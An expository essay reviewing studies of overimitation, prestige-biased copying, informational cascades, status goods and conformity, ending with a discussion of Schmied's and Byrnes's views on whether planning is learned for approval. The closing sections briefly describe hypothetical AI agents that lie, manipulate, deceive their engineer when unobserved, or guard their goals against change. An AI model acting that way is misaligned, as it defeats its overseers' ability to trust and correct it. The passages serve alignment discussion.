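*Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children* (Horner and Whiten, 2005) compared 12 young chimpanzees at a Ugandan sanctuary with 16 children aged three and four at Scottish nurseries. An adult showed each one how to get a reward out of a box with a stick. The adult first removed a bolt from the top of the box and poked the stick into the hole beneath, then opened a door at the front and used the stick to pull out the reward. The steps at the top were useless because a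 barrier under the hole kept the stick away from the reward. The barrier was hidden when the box was opaque but visible when it was clear.

The table gives the percentage of pokes that went into the useless hole, for the median animal or child in each group:

| | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees who had the opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees who had the clear box first | 8% | 0% |
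| Children who had the opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children who had the clear box first | 80% | 75% |

The children copied the useless step whether or not they could see what it did. The chimpanzees copied it when the box was opaque, but mostly skipped it when the box was clear. Those that started with the clear box also skipped the step on the opaque one, apparently because they remembered what they had learned.

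The children were probably not simply trying to please the adult. In a pilot study, some children had said they thought the game was about copying. Horner and Whiten therefore told the children in the main study to do whatever they thought necessary to get the reward, a sticker, and left the room while a hidden camera recorded them. But each child had seen the adult do the useless step three times before their first turn, which may have made it look important. Horner and Whiten cite another experiment in which three-year-olds left out a useless step after the adult said "Oops".

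Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, named this behaviour and argued that it comes from a mistaken belief about how objects work. Children grow up among tools whose workings they can't see, so they may automatically assume that whatever an adult does to an object on purpose is necessary.

To test this, they first trained 63 children aged three to five to spot useless steps. For example, the experimenter tapped a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid, and praised children who called the tapping silly. He then opened unfamiliar, mostly transparent puzzle boxes using both useful and useless steps, and left the room. The children still copied the useless steps. Depending on the box, their odds of doing so were 5 to 147 times higher than for children who had never seen him open it. Those who had done best in the training copied just as much as the others.

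Lyons and colleagues then pretended that the experiment was over. The experimenter said that he was in a hurry and asked each child to check whether his assistant had put the toys back in the boxes. This gave the children a reason to be quick, but on two of the three boxes they copied the useless steps about as often as before. On the third, they performed them less often, though still much more often than children who had not seen them demonstrated. In another experiment, the experimenter warned 29 children that he might do something silly and told them not to copy it. The warning made no significant difference, but with so few children the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

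The children improved on some of the experimenter's methods. When he turned a cage by an awkward handle, 78% of those who copied this useless step found an easier way to turn it. They seem to have wanted to save effort, and to have turned the cage because they thought they had to. If so, overimitation is compatible with maximising utility, because the child wants the toy and acts sensibly on a false belief about how to get it.

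Adults' copying is harder to explain this way. For *Social Learning in the Real-World* (2016), Whiten, Allan and colleagues put a puzzle box among the public exhibits at Edinburgh Zoo. A researcher posing as a visitor opened it with a mixture of useful and useless steps as real visitors approached. Most of the children and adults who then tried the box copied every useless step, although nobody had asked them to and they didn't know they were in an experiment. According to *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans Best Explained as the Result of an Evolved Conformist Bias?*, earlier studies found that adults copy useless steps more faithfully than preschoolers do. It seems unlikely that adults understand simple boxes less well than four-year-olds. They may suspect a hidden mechanism, or think an extra poke is worth making to be sure of the reward.

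Another explanation is that people copy to belong. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* (2025) describes this view and evidence that children copy differently when learning a practical skill than when learning a social convention. Both explanations may be partly right. In *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* (2021), children copied kind and unkind adults equally at first, but favoured the kind ones once they knew there was more than one way to do the task.

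Marin, Richert and Fong (2026), in *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children's overimitation*, think the usual experiments can't settle how children imitate others. Most of them use a box with a reward inside, so a child may copy everything because she wants the reward. Many researchers also give a child the same score whether she taps the box once or five times, although the exact number matters in many rituals. Marin and colleagues report that children in some studies copied people they knew most, while in others they most copied strangers or even non-human demonstrators such as puppets and robots.

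Studies of overimitation, the copying of useless steps, also give little support to prestige bias. Jiménez and Mesoudi describe a 2016 experiment by Chudek and two colleagues in which bystanders again watched one adult and ignored another. Children aged two to seven copied useless steps equally often from both. In an earlier study by Nicola McGuigan, five-year-olds copied more useless steps from their head teacher than from a stranger, but they also knew the head teacher better and were used to obeying her.

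### Farmers who had no idea what barley yields

Henrich, in *Decision-making, Cultural Transmission and Adaptation in Economic Anthropology*, argues that adults, too, get much of their economic behaviour by copying. He says farmers often lack the information they would need to weigh the costs and benefits of their options, which is how many anthropologists explain what farmers do.

Henrich interviewed 63 Mapuche farmers in southern Chile. All of them planted wheat every year, and 60 had never planted barley, even though their main worry was lack of rain and barley copes with drought better than wheat. Local agronomists recommended barley and offered seed to get farmers started. When he asked why they didn't plant it, the farmers gave 18 reasons. The most common, given by about one in five, was that nobody there planted it.

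None of the obvious costs and benefits could explain the pattern. When Henrich suggested that barley might yield poorly, ten farmers disagreed and nine agreed, but hardly any in either group planned to plant it. Of the 61 farmers he asked about the price, 57 didn't know it, and the other four thought barley sold for at least as much as wheat. Nobody in a sample of 20 thought barley would be more work. Some farmers remembered that their fathers or grandfathers had grown it, and a few mentioned a crop disease from that time. Most farmers now disinfect their wheat seed and could treat barley the same way, and none gave the disease as a reason for avoiding barley.

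Henrich's second example is a practice that works well, though the people who follow it don't know why. The Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon clear gardens by cutting and burning forest, and the ash fertilises the soil. The farmers he interviewed saw no general link between burning and better soil. They burned because it made the ground easier to plant and walk on, and said they would stop if they had a machine to clear the land.

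Henrich also doubts that people could do the calculations even if they had the information. He cites an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which students guessed whether a researcher had drawn a sample from a population of men or of women. Most thought that one person of average male height was better evidence of a male population than six people whose average height was slightly lower, although the six are much stronger evidence. A farmer who reasoned like this would change crops after a single good harvest on a trial plot.

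Henrich argues that selective copying over several generations can give people practices that suit their surroundings. He imagines a group of foragers who always copy whoever has the most children. If some ways of hunting or preparing food help people raise more children, those ways will spread, even if nobody compares them with the alternatives.

Chellappoo describes an example from Henrich's later work, the preparation of cassava in parts of South America. Some varieties contain dangerous amounts of cyanide, and removing it takes several steps over several days. Cassava stops tasting bitter before it is safe, and the poisoning is slow, so a cook who skipped steps to save time might not notice the harm for years. She is better off copying the whole procedure, including the steps that seem useless.

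Selective copying could therefore make people act as if they maximised something without calculating it. But in Henrich's example the foragers' customs come to maximise the number of children they raise, which may not be what any of them wants most. The barley case also shows that copying can preserve a custom after the reason for it has gone. And "nobody here plants that" is a reason to follow the majority rather than the prestigious. The few farmers who had taken an interest in barley provide slightly better evidence of prestige. One got the idea while working on a large commercial farm, another from a friend who advised farmers for a living, and a third from the second, his neighbour.

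### When copying is the best policy

A defender of utility maximisation can reply that these farmers were right to copy, given what they would have lost by finding out for themselves. Suppose one of two crops would yield 10 sacks more than the other, but a farmer doesn't know which. She could grow both on trial plots for a season and then plant the better one, but she would lose 4 sacks to the trial, so she would end up 6 sacks better off than if she had planted the worse crop. If her neighbours have chosen the better crop 80% of the time, copying one of them gains her 8 sacks on average. Copying beats the trial whenever neighbours are right more than 60% of the time. If the farmers whom everyone consults are right 90% of the time, copying one of them gains her 9 sacks on average, so a utility maximiser would copy them instead of other neighbours.

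If a new disease arrives and her neighbours' choices become no better than a coin toss, copying is worth only 5 sacks, so she should stop copying and run the trial. Henrich reports a similar result from a computer simulation he built with Robert Boyd. Populations that began by learning almost everything individually came to rely heavily on copying, except when conditions changed very quickly or the problems were easy.

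Chellappoo uses this kind of reasoning against prestige bias itself, comparing it with the simpler explanation that people pursue their goals and copy whoever seems likely to help. If people stop copying prestigious people whenever it would be unwise, the two explanations predict much the same behaviour. Prestige bias makes different predictions only if people follow prestige fairly rigidly, even when they have better information. She also doubts that experiments always measure prestige in the usual sense of the word. The woman whom bystanders watched for ten seconds, for example, was not famous.

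### How rigidly people follow prestige

Atkisson, O'Brien and Mesoudi (2012), in *Adult Learners in a Novel Environment Use Prestige-Biased Social Learning*, gave people a chance to switch to better information. They asked 113 American students to design virtual arrowheads and paid them more if their hunts went well. Students could change their own design, at a cost, or copy one of five others. Before copying, they could see how long other players had supposedly spent looking at a design. In fact, the other players did not exist and the viewing times were random. (Atkisson and colleagues excluded the 27% of students who had not believed in them.)

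Students preferred to copy designs that others had apparently looked at for longer. In the last of three rounds, they also saw figures for hunting success, which were more useful. A maximiser who understood this would have relied mainly on success, but the students gave the two kinds of information about equal weight. This is some evidence of a rigid bias, but Jiménez and Mesoudi suggest that the students may have got used to relying on viewing times in the first two rounds, when they had no better information. The researchers would like someone to repeat the experiment with success figures from the start.

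Other experiments in their review found more flexibility. Alberto Acerbi and Jamshid Tehrani asked people how much they liked various quotations. Crediting a quotation to someone famous, such as Vincent van Gogh, instead of an invented, unknown person made no detectable difference. People's ratings depended instead on the words themselves, as measured by how much other people had liked them with no name attached. We would expect this if people use prestige only when they can't judge for themselves. In a study of portraits, telling people that the pictures belonged to the Museum of Modern Art in New York had little influence on laypeople but made art experts like them more. Perhaps experts find art harder to judge because they look for more in it, and so use the museum's choice as information. Or perhaps they care more about agreeing with the museum, for the sake of approval. The study doesn't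 separate these explanations.

The benefit of copying prestigious people also depends on whether they are more skilled. Jiménez and Mesoudi found good evidence that they are among the Hadza, who hunt and gather in Tanzania. Hunters with more prestige had better aim, could pull stronger bows and knew more about animal calls, though their eyesight was no better. Among the Tsimane of Bolivia, good hunters were widely respected, but men gained extra influence in village meetings from education and fluent Spanish, not from hunting skill. The Tsimane seem to have kept respecting good hunters even as other skills became more useful, so a young man who copied the most respected hunters would have learned skills that mattered more in his grandparents' time.

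## Investors and cardholders: separating learning from status

A utility maximiser may copy her neighbours because they know something she doesn't. If she copies them to keep up with them, economists have to include other people in her utility function. Experiments with clients of a Brazilian brokerage and an Indonesian bank have separated these two motives fairly well.

### Following two neighbours against your own evidence

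*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that rational people can copy one another until a whole crowd makes the same mistake. Abhijit Banerjee independently published a similar model the same year.

In the basic model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something new. Each person sees what everyone before her chose and has a private signal, a clue only she can see. Suppose the new thing is a crop, equally likely to be good or bad. A good crop is worth 1 to a farmer and a bad one 0, and planting costs 1/2, so a farmer should plant if she thinks the crop is more likely to be good than bad. Each farmer's signal is right two times in three.

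The first farmer plants if his signal is good, so the second farmer can work out what he saw. If he planted and her own signal is also good, she plants too. If hers is bad, the two signals cancel out and she tosses a coin. Now suppose both of them planted, but the third farmer's signal is bad. Bayes' rule tells us how likely the crop is to be good, and we can apply it by counting cases in 54 imaginary villages:

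| | Villages with a good crop | Villages with a bad crop |
|---|---|---|
| All villages | 27 | 27 |
| The first farmer plants | 18 | 9 |
| The second farmer also plants | 15 | 6 |
| The third farmer's signal is bad | 5 | 4 |

The third farmer must be in one of the nine villages in the last row, and the crop is good in five of them. She should therefore plant it, against her own signal. (If the second farmer always followed her own signal instead of tossing a coin, the chance of a good crop would be even higher, at two in three.)

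The third farmer would also have planted if her signal had been good, so the fourth farmer learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position she was, so he should plant too, and so should everyone after him. Bikhchandani and colleagues call this an informational cascade. With these signals, the farmers will eventually settle on the wrong choice two times in seven. A farmer who relied only on his own signal would be wrong one time in three, so watching a long line of other people hardly helps. If the farmers could see each other's signals as well as their choices, a long enough run of bad signals would change their minds.

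Cascades are also easy to break, because a thousand planters provide no more evidence than the first two. Suppose a public trial, which is also right two times in three, finds that the crop is bad. Before the trial, a farmer with a bad signal faces odds of 5 to 4 in favour of the crop. After it, the odds are 8 to 5 against, so she stops planting. But Bikhchandani and colleagues argue that a custom sustained by punishment or a taste for conformity gets harder to break as more people follow it.

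If the Mapuche farmers' avoidance of barley had been a cascade, the agronomists' advice should have broken it. Either the farmers didn't trust the advice, or they weren't simply learning from each other.

### A lottery that separates wanting from having

People who see a friend buy something usually also see the friend own it, so it is hard to tell which influenced them. Bursztyn, Ederer and colleagues (2014) used a lottery to separate the two influences in *Understanding Mechanisms Underlying Peer Effects*.

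A large Brazilian brokerage created an investment that clients could not buy elsewhere or resell. Its brokers phoned 150 pairs of clients who were friends or relatives, starting with one member of each pair, chosen at random. The minimum investment was 2,000 reais (over $1,000), about half the median client's monthly income. The brokers explained that supply was limited, so a computer would approve or reject each purchase with equal chances. They called the other member later that day.

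In 78 pairs, the client the broker called first had asked to buy. The broker then told the second client, at random, either nothing about this or both what his peer had chosen and how the lottery had turned out. Among the clients who were told, those whose peer lost the lottery learned just as much about the peer's opinion of the investment as those whose peer won, and the two groups differed only in whether the peer owned the asset.

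| What the client heard about the peer | Number of clients | Share who chose to buy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26 | 42% |
| The peer wanted the asset but lost the lottery | 24 | 71% |
| The peer wanted the asset and got it | 28 | 93% |

Learning of the peer's choice therefore raised purchases by 29 percentage points, and the peer's owning the asset added another 22. Chance alone would produce differences this large only about 4% of the time in each case, but the groups were so small that the true effects could be much smaller or larger. Similar tastes among friends don't seem to matter much here, because 39% of clients whose peer had turned the asset down bought it when they were told nothing about the peer.

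The learning looks sensible, because clients who knew less seemed to rely more on their peers. Clients who rated their own financial knowledge as low were 58 percentage points more likely to buy if they heard that their peer had wanted the asset, while those who rated it higher hardly responded. In a survey later that year, the brokerage asked clients whose peer had lost the lottery whether the peer's choice had improved their opinion of the asset. Among those who had rated their knowledge as low, 92% said yes, compared with 11% of the others.

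The effect of possession is harder to interpret. Among clients who bought after hearing that their peer had got the asset, 60% said that wanting the same return as the peer was a significant factor, and 44% said the same about being able to discuss the investment with the peer. But the brokers asked clients about these motives directly, which may have encouraged them to agree.

The asset may have seemed better to clients once their peer owned it. In the survey, 74% of clients whose peer had won the lottery said their opinion of it had improved, compared with 57% of those whose peer had lost, but chance could easily explain this gap. Even clients whose opinion had not improved were more likely to buy if their peer had won (71% compared with 56%). Some clients may also have felt guilty about taking what a friend had just failed to get. If so, the experiment's estimate of the wish to keep up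 is too high, but these clients still cared about more than their own returns.

Wanting what a friend has is also different from wanting admiration. The peer did not know that the client would get an offer, so the client could turn it down without losing face. And the experimenters varied what the peer owned, not how much anyone admired him.

### The same benefits on a gold or a platinum card

In *Status Goods*, Bursztyn, Ferman and colleagues (2017) tested whether people want to be seen as rich. They worked with an Indonesian bank that normally reserved its platinum credit card for people earning at least 500 million rupiah a year (about $35,500). Only about 10% of its active cardholders qualified. In 2015, the bank phoned 835 holders of its gold card and offered them all the platinum benefits for an extra $26 a year. Some were offered the benefits on the dark purple platinum card, and the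 others on a new gold card that looked just like their old one.

At this price, 21.0% of customers offered the platinum card accepted it, compared with 13.7% of those offered the same benefits on a gold card. The callers told both groups that the bank had picked them at random, so that the offer would not flatter them. They told a third group that it was among the bank's top customers, and 23.0% of that group took the platinum card. From the response to a later discount, Bursztyn and colleagues estimate that customers valued the card's status at about $15.50 a year on average, but they call this figure only suggestive.

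Few customers seem to have turned down the gold version because they doubted the benefits or resented not getting the real card. When the researchers surveyed people who had refused it, only 1% doubted that the benefits would be the same and nobody reported taking offence. The wording of the sales calls is a more serious problem, because the callers described the platinum card as elegant and said that everybody would notice it. Some of the extra demand may have come from this sales talk, or from people who just preferred purple.

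A smaller experiment dealt with the question of colour. The bank told 93 platinum cardholders that it might introduce a diamond card, with a different design but no extra benefits, for slightly more than they already paid. It also told 42 of them that it had lowered the income requirement for the platinum card, and that newly qualified people could not apply for the diamond one. Demand for the diamond card was 40.5% among those 42 and 21.6% among the rest. A gap this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. Liking the design cannot explain the gap, because everyone heard the same description of the card.

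People also seem to use the platinum card where others can see it. Bursztyn and colleagues compared customers just above and just below the credit limit that separated platinum cards from gold ones. Restaurants, bars and similar places accounted for about 18% of platinum transactions and 11% of gold ones. Within each type of card, customers with higher credit limits did not make a larger share of their transactions in these places. Platinum holders did not eat out noticeably more often, and 48% of them owned another card that offered cash back, while the platinum card offered none in restaurants. But nobody assigned the cards at random, so people who like to show off may have been more likely to get a platinum card.

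The researchers then tested whether people want status goods less when they already feel good about themselves. They asked some people to describe something that had made them proud, and others to describe a neutral topic such as a film. Among 167 of the bank's customers, recalling a proud moment seemed to reduce demand for the platinum card, but the estimate was too imprecise to rely on. So they ran a similar experiment online with 405 people, who chose between a $500 voucher for Old Navy, an ordinary clothing shop, and a voucher for the luxury brand Armani. When the Armani voucher was also worth $500, about 30% of the control group preferred it, compared with about 22% of the group that recalled a proud moment. That group chose Armani less often at all five voucher values tested, and if the proud memory had no effect, a combined difference this large would occur only about 3% of the time.

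The explanation is less certain than the effect. Recalling a proud moment raised scores on a standard self-esteem questionnaire only slightly, and it may have changed something else, such as self-control. Armani clothes may also be better made, so people may not have chosen them purely for status. In the control group, people with higher self-esteem wanted the Armani voucher about as often as everyone else.

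### Status in the utility function

An economist can add status to the utility function, so that the customer pays for admiration just as she pays for dinner.

Postlewaite (2010), in *Social Norms and Preferences*, thinks it is too easy to explain behaviour by saying that people have a taste for following their community's norms. We can say this whatever the norms are, which is another form of the problem of redescribing outcomes. Postlewaite argues that economics owes much of its success to restricting the preferences it assumes people have.

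He prefers to assume ordinary tastes and show how a concern for status could grow out of them. In a model he built with Harold Cole and George Mailath, parents care only about their own consumption and their sons' welfare. Couples share what they have, so everyone wants a rich spouse, and the richest men marry the richest women. Parents therefore save more than they otherwise would, to move their sons up the ranking. They look as if they care about rank, but they only want what rank can get. (Their efforts largely cancel out, because everyone saves more and the ranking stays the same.)

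This model makes testable predictions, whereas simply assuming a general taste for status does not. Suppose 100 sons have fortunes spread evenly between $0 and $100,000. An extra $10,000 moves a son past about ten rivals. If the fortunes are instead spread between $40,000 and $60,000, it can move him past about 50, so parents have more reason to save. Where sons inherit their rank regardless of wealth, extra money doesn't improve their rank, so parents should save less.

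Conformity can also arise among people who don't want to conform. Postlewaite imagines two friends, Andy and Bob, who eat out together and split the bill. Andy would rather work less and eat cheaply, while Bob likes to work and eat well. Andy has to work more to pay for the dinners. Bob has less to spend his money on, so he works less. An observer would see the friends' working hours become more alike, although neither cares how much the other works.

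Postlewaite concedes that people sometimes seem to care about rank itself. Someone may be thrilled to beat the record score in a video game even if nobody else will ever know. He also thinks natural selection could have produced this desire, since high-ranking animals in many species get more food and more mates.

The platinum card results can support a status term if we restrict it to the value customers place on what a card leads other people to believe about their income. Customers who value this should want the diamond card more when the platinum card becomes easier to get, and they did. If demand had stayed the same or fallen, that would have counted against this version of the theory.

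The self-esteem result suggests that a few minutes of writing can change how much money people will give up for status, which looks like a change in the utility function. A defender of utility maximisation can add self-image as another good and assume that people value a boost to it less when they already have plenty, an interpretation that Bursztyn and colleagues also consider. This predicts that other boosts to self-image will also reduce demand for luxury brands.

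A restricted status term also does not specify what earns status. A platinum card may impress people in Jakarta, but it might do the opposite in an Amish community, where people avoid cars and mobile phones. We would need to know what a person's neighbours admire before we could predict her choices, which concedes much of the imitation account.

### Copying that teaches nothing

Copying would be hardest to reconcile with the standard account if people gave something up to do it, learned nothing from it, and could not be seen doing it. *Conformity in the lab* (Goeree and Yariv, 2015) tested whether people would give up useful information to see what others had chosen. Subjects made a decision one at a time. Before deciding, each could either receive an informative private signal or see the choices of earlier subjects who had not taken a private signal. Those choices were based on no evidence,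 so they could not help anyone decide.

Subjects nevertheless chose to see them 34% of the time, and then followed them in 88% of cases. The costly step was giving up the signal. After that, subjects lost nothing by following, because without useful information they could do no better than guess. When the stakes were five times higher, subjects still chose the useless history nearly half the time.

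Some subjects may have copied because they didn't want to earn less than everyone else. Goeree and Yariv tested this by paying everyone in a group according to the majority's choice, so copying could not protect anyone from earning less than the others. Under this rule, subjects chose the history 51% of the time, but only 59% of those who chose it followed the majority.

Misunderstanding explains part of the result. Goeree and Yariv's *Appendix for "Conformity in the Lab"* (2014) reports that 28% of subjects in the individual version seemed confused when they explained their decisions afterwards. Some thought they would see everybody's earlier choices, which would have been useful information. Among subjects who did not seem confused, the share choosing the history was 17%, falling to 12% in later rounds. These figures leave out the first three people in each sequence. Goeree and Yariv suspect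 that 28% is too high, since people may invent reasons for what they have done.

Crosetto and Filippin (2017) argue that the experiment supports the view that people have a taste for conforming. But someone might also look at what others chose out of curiosity, and then follow them because she may as well. The decisions were also partly visible to others, because anyone who chose the history was added to what later subjects could look at.

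People will also pay to see others' choices even when it does them little good. In *Social learning through endogenous information acquisition*, subjects started with some private information and could pay to see earlier decisions. Their predictions often became less accurate when they did, partly because they tended to conform. In another experiment, by Andrew Schotter and colleagues, subjects were more willing to follow a predecessor's advice than to copy his action, although in theory the two were equally informative. A person who only wanted information would have treated them alike, unless she thought people give advice more carefully than they act.

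Yet people can also rely too little on others. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2015), in *Lone Wolf or Herd Animal?*, asked subjects to choose between a private signal and other people's past guesses, and varied how often the right answer changed. The better choice depended on the setting, because past guesses go out of date sooner when the answer changes often. About as many subjects relied too much on their own signals as on other people's guesses. If most people had a strong taste for conforming, we would expect errors to lean towards copying. Duffy, Hopkins and colleagues (2019), in *Information choice in a social learning experiment*, also found that people differ in both how rational and how biased they are.

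These laboratory studies test whether people follow others in general, not whether they favour people of high status. Even if someone copied an admired stranger in private, at a cost, and learned nothing from it, a defender of utility maximisation could still say that she enjoys doing so. Postlewaite would not take a pen from a colleague's desk even if he were certain that nobody would find out, and he traces this to his mother's approval and disapproval when he was a child. The feeling remains although she is no longer there to approve. Such a person may well be maximising a utility function that other people's approval helped to shape.

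## The proposal that long-term planning is itself learned for approval

On the strongest version of the imitation account, people have no general ability to plan for distant goals, and they copy even the habits that look like planning. A farmer who saves seed for next year copied that habit from others, just as she copied her neighbours' choice of crops. Elias Schmied defends this view in *Social agency*, an essay he wrote in 2023 and posted in 2026. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) argues that people do plan, but that an inborn pleasure in being admired largely determines which plans appeal to them. Neither essay reports experiments, so the evidence for both is indirect.

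### Planning as a collection of copied habits

Schmied thinks that what looks like long-term planning is a set of separate habits, which people pick up from others mostly because they want to be a certain kind of person. He thinks people never develop a general ability to predict the results of their actions and pick the best one. Many theorists assume that they do, and that a child's reflexes develop first into rules of thumb and later into this ability.

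A student about to finish high school starts comparing colleges. She seems to be working towards long-term goals, but Schmied thinks she does it because it is the normal thing to do, because nothing else occurs to her, or because the kind of person she wants to be would do it. He thinks all long-term planning happens for reasons like these, though they are usually subtler.

If so, we need to explain why people's habits serve their goals so well. Schmied answers that habits which happened to serve some goal brought success and status, so others copied them. Henrich explains farming customs in a similar way. In Silicon Valley, for example, people admire successful start-up founders. The role requires a founder to describe herself as pursuing a goal, and it comes with habits such as working hard, changing course and asking for help. Someone who copies this role will act much like an agent with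 a goal.

Schmied's main evidence is introspection. In 2022 he began to watch for impulses that looked like long-term planning, and found only simple habits set off by whatever was on his mind. This is weak evidence, because people can do complicated things without noticing how, like the cyclist who leans at the right angle. He also argues that people are so inflexible that a theory of planning needs too many exceptions. But his own theory doesn't predict those exceptions in detail. For instance, it doesn't imply that the Berkeley students would postpone some of their work.

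Schmied calls the essay a braindump, admits he barely knows the relevant fields, and deliberately hedges less than he normally would. He also allows for some real planning, as when someone imagines how it would feel to have her dream job and works backwards from there. His more modest claim is that planning far ahead is too hard to compute, so people depend more than we think on learned ideas of what to do.

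### A reward for being admired

Byrnes starts from the idea that the brain has built-in rewards, such as the pleasure of eating when hungry. He calls one of them Approval Reward. When you and someone you like or admire are paying attention to each other, that person's pleasure feels good to you and their displeasure feels bad. The brain generalises from such moments, so just imagining the person's reaction also feels good or bad. Byrnes thinks this happens to most people thousands of times a day.

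Several familiar motives would follow. A teenager whose friends like baggy jeans feels proud wearing them even when she is alone, because she half-imagines her friends seeing her. She follows her friends' other norms for the same reason, and mocks people who break them. She also seeks status, because she enjoys it when people are glad to see her.

Approval Reward could also make long-term plans attractive from the start. An 18-year-old who wants to be a doctor has never been one, so she cannot have learned from experience that being one is rewarding. Something has to make a chemistry class appealing now, and Byrnes thinks it is almost always approval. Someone saving for a car can feel proud today and tell her friends how the plan is going.

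We can add this to the beta-delta formula. Suppose saving this week's money means giving up 5 units of pleasure now for 8 later. With a β of 0.5, the later pleasure counts as only 4, so she spends the money. If pride in saving gives her another 2 today, she saves it. People may therefore look patient when they are enjoying an immediate reward. The same motive could lead them to make plans they don't keep, since announcing a plan can win admiration before they do any of the work.

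Byrnes's other example is "earning to give", taking a well-paid job to donate the money. He says most people used to assume that anyone who claimed to do this really wanted the perks, because they couldn't see what approval it would bring. It became more common once a community formed that admired it. But that community also spread the arguments for earning to give, so its members may have learned from one another as well as sought each other's approval.

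A perfect planner would not need Approval Reward, because she would fit in only when it was useful. Byrnes thinks evolution made people want to fit in for its own sake because they plan too badly to rely on working out when it is useful. He compares this with pain. People who cannot feel it are often careless about injuries, even though they know the consequences.

### Wanting to want something

AI theorists often imagine an agent that cares only about outcomes, and would lie or manipulate people whenever that helped. Such an agent's preferences about its own desires follow from its goals. If it wants to cure cancer, it also wants to keep wanting to, because otherwise it would be less likely to find a cure.

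Byrnes thinks that people's preferences about their own desires mostly come from Approval Reward. We want the desires that our friends and idols would admire if they could read our minds. This gives us little reason to protect our present goals, so we usually don't mind if our values change over the years. Approval Reward also explains how someone can want sweets but wish she didn't, or dislike homework but wish she enjoyed it.

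For this to work, the reward has to respond to a person's thoughts as well as her behaviour. Suppose an engineer secretly presses a reward button whenever he notices his robot following a rule. Byrnes expects the robot to learn to want to be noticed following rules, and to deceive the engineer when it can. A person gets the reward from her own thoughts about how she would look to others, so she can take pride in following a rule when nobody is watching.

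This suggests another interpretation of the planner and the doer. Byrnes imagines someone who likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If her friends admire people who spend time outdoors, she will think of walking as what she really wants and of reading as a lapse. If they admire well-read people, she will think the opposite. Her "planner" may then consist of the desires her friends admire, whether or not those desires concern the long term. Admired desires and long-term desires are hard to tell apart because most people admire prudence. A researcher could look for groups that admire recklessness and see whether their members try to stop themselves from being careful.

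### Ordering a cake a week ahead

Byrnes and Schmied disagree about how someone comes to order a cake for next week. In Byrnes's example, a man once ate a slice of prinsesstårta, a kind of cake, and loved it. That first bite taught his brain to treat the thought of eating the cake as good. His mental model of the world, which he built up largely by predicting what will happen next, includes bakeries and telephones. An idle thought about the cake feels slightly good, a workable plan to get one feels better, and deciding to carry out the plan feels better still. His brain tends to keep a thought that feels better than the last one and drop one that feels worse, so he moves from daydreaming to placing an order.

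One reader objected that a vivid fantasy brings the cake to mind more strongly than a trip to a cash machine to get money for eggs and milk. Byrnes replied that the brain can tell fantasies from workable plans, and learns early in life that plans are more likely to lead to the real thing. He added this to his account, but he doesn't know how the brain makes the distinction.

Schmied instead objects that the reward comes a week after the phone call, so it is unclear how the brain could learn that the call led to it. He thinks people learn from others both that food arrives if you order it and the habit of ordering ahead. He enjoys cake too, but says it has never occurred to him to order food a week in advance. People may also like to see themselves as disciplined, or as people who treat themselves.

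The delay seems less of a problem than Schmied suggests. One bite is enough to make the cake attractive, and the man knows that bakeries supply what people order, so he can decide to call without a reward having strengthened the habit of calling. He probably learned about bakeries from other people, but learning a fact is different from copying a plan. If his usual bakery closes, a man who is planning will look for another one, while a man with only a habit will be stuck unless he has also copied a habit for that situation.

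The two accounts differ less if he feels sick on the day he has to order. He knows he will want the cake next week, but the thought of it is unpleasant now. Byrnes suggests that he may place the order by picturing himself as a sensible person with good foresight. He would then be using his model of the world to make the plan, and acting on it because it fits his self-image.

### Problems that nobody has shown you how to solve

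The accounts suggest different predictions for three kinds of cases:

| | Schmied | Byrnes |
|---|---|---|
| A new problem with distant results | People struggle unless they have copied habits that fit | People work out a plan from what they know |
| A choice nobody sees | People keep up the habits they have copied | People often follow norms out of pride |
| A person who cares little about approval | She never learns to plan far ahead | She can plan well, but is ruthless |

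Ordinary errands seem to support Byrnes's view of new problems. Someone who has had one good meal at a restaurant can go back a month later, allow for the holiday bus timetable and walk around roadworks on the way to the stop. She has never practised that sequence, but it will probably work the first time.

One reader of *Social agency* said that if he were locked in a room with a pack of cards and the rules of solitaire, he would get better at the game without copying anybody. Schmied agreed, but thinks people can learn alone only when they see the results quickly. Another reader thought chess players copy the idea of looking several moves ahead, then learn from their own games which ways of doing it work.

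A third reader described getting a visa to live in the UK. The reader compared types of visa, worked out when they needed to graduate, estimated the chance of success from other people's applications, and wrote their own application to suit how they thought officials would score it. Schmied answered that the reader must have absorbed most of these ideas earlier out of a wish to be diligent or clever. He said he can't remember the capital of the Congo because knowing it was never part of who he wanted to be.

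Schmied may be right about where the reader got the ideas, but this doesn't explain how the reader combined them to fit their own dates. Arranging copied steps into a new sequence that reaches a goal is planning. A person may also copy some of the steps without wanting anyone's approval. One commenter made a similar distinction between learning from other people and learning how to please them.

Another reader suggested that planning could develop without any social reward. If a short plan works better than expected, a person may come to rely on planning for longer problems. Schmied asked where the first plan would come from. His own account must likewise explain where the first useful habit came from, and his explanation is that culture kept whatever happened to work. A person can also use trial and error, though she can try far fewer careers than a culture can.

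Byrnes thinks planning explains most of what people can achieve, while Approval Reward mainly affects what they want. He doubts that anyone would have invented science and technology if everybody had cared only about appearances.

### Choices that nobody sees

Byrnes is less certain about how far people follow norms in private. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) presents an argument between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist notes that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed, and says this would stop working for an agent so powerful that getting caught seemed impossible. The optimist replies that pride doesn't need a real audience. People care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and nobody tries to brainwash a cartoon character into liking them. The pessimist points out that people do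 start behaving badly when they are isolated or have unchecked power over others.

Copying in private is compatible with both accounts. Children repeated useless steps after the experimenter had left the room, but they may have been following a habit, imagining his approval or acting on a mistaken belief about the box.

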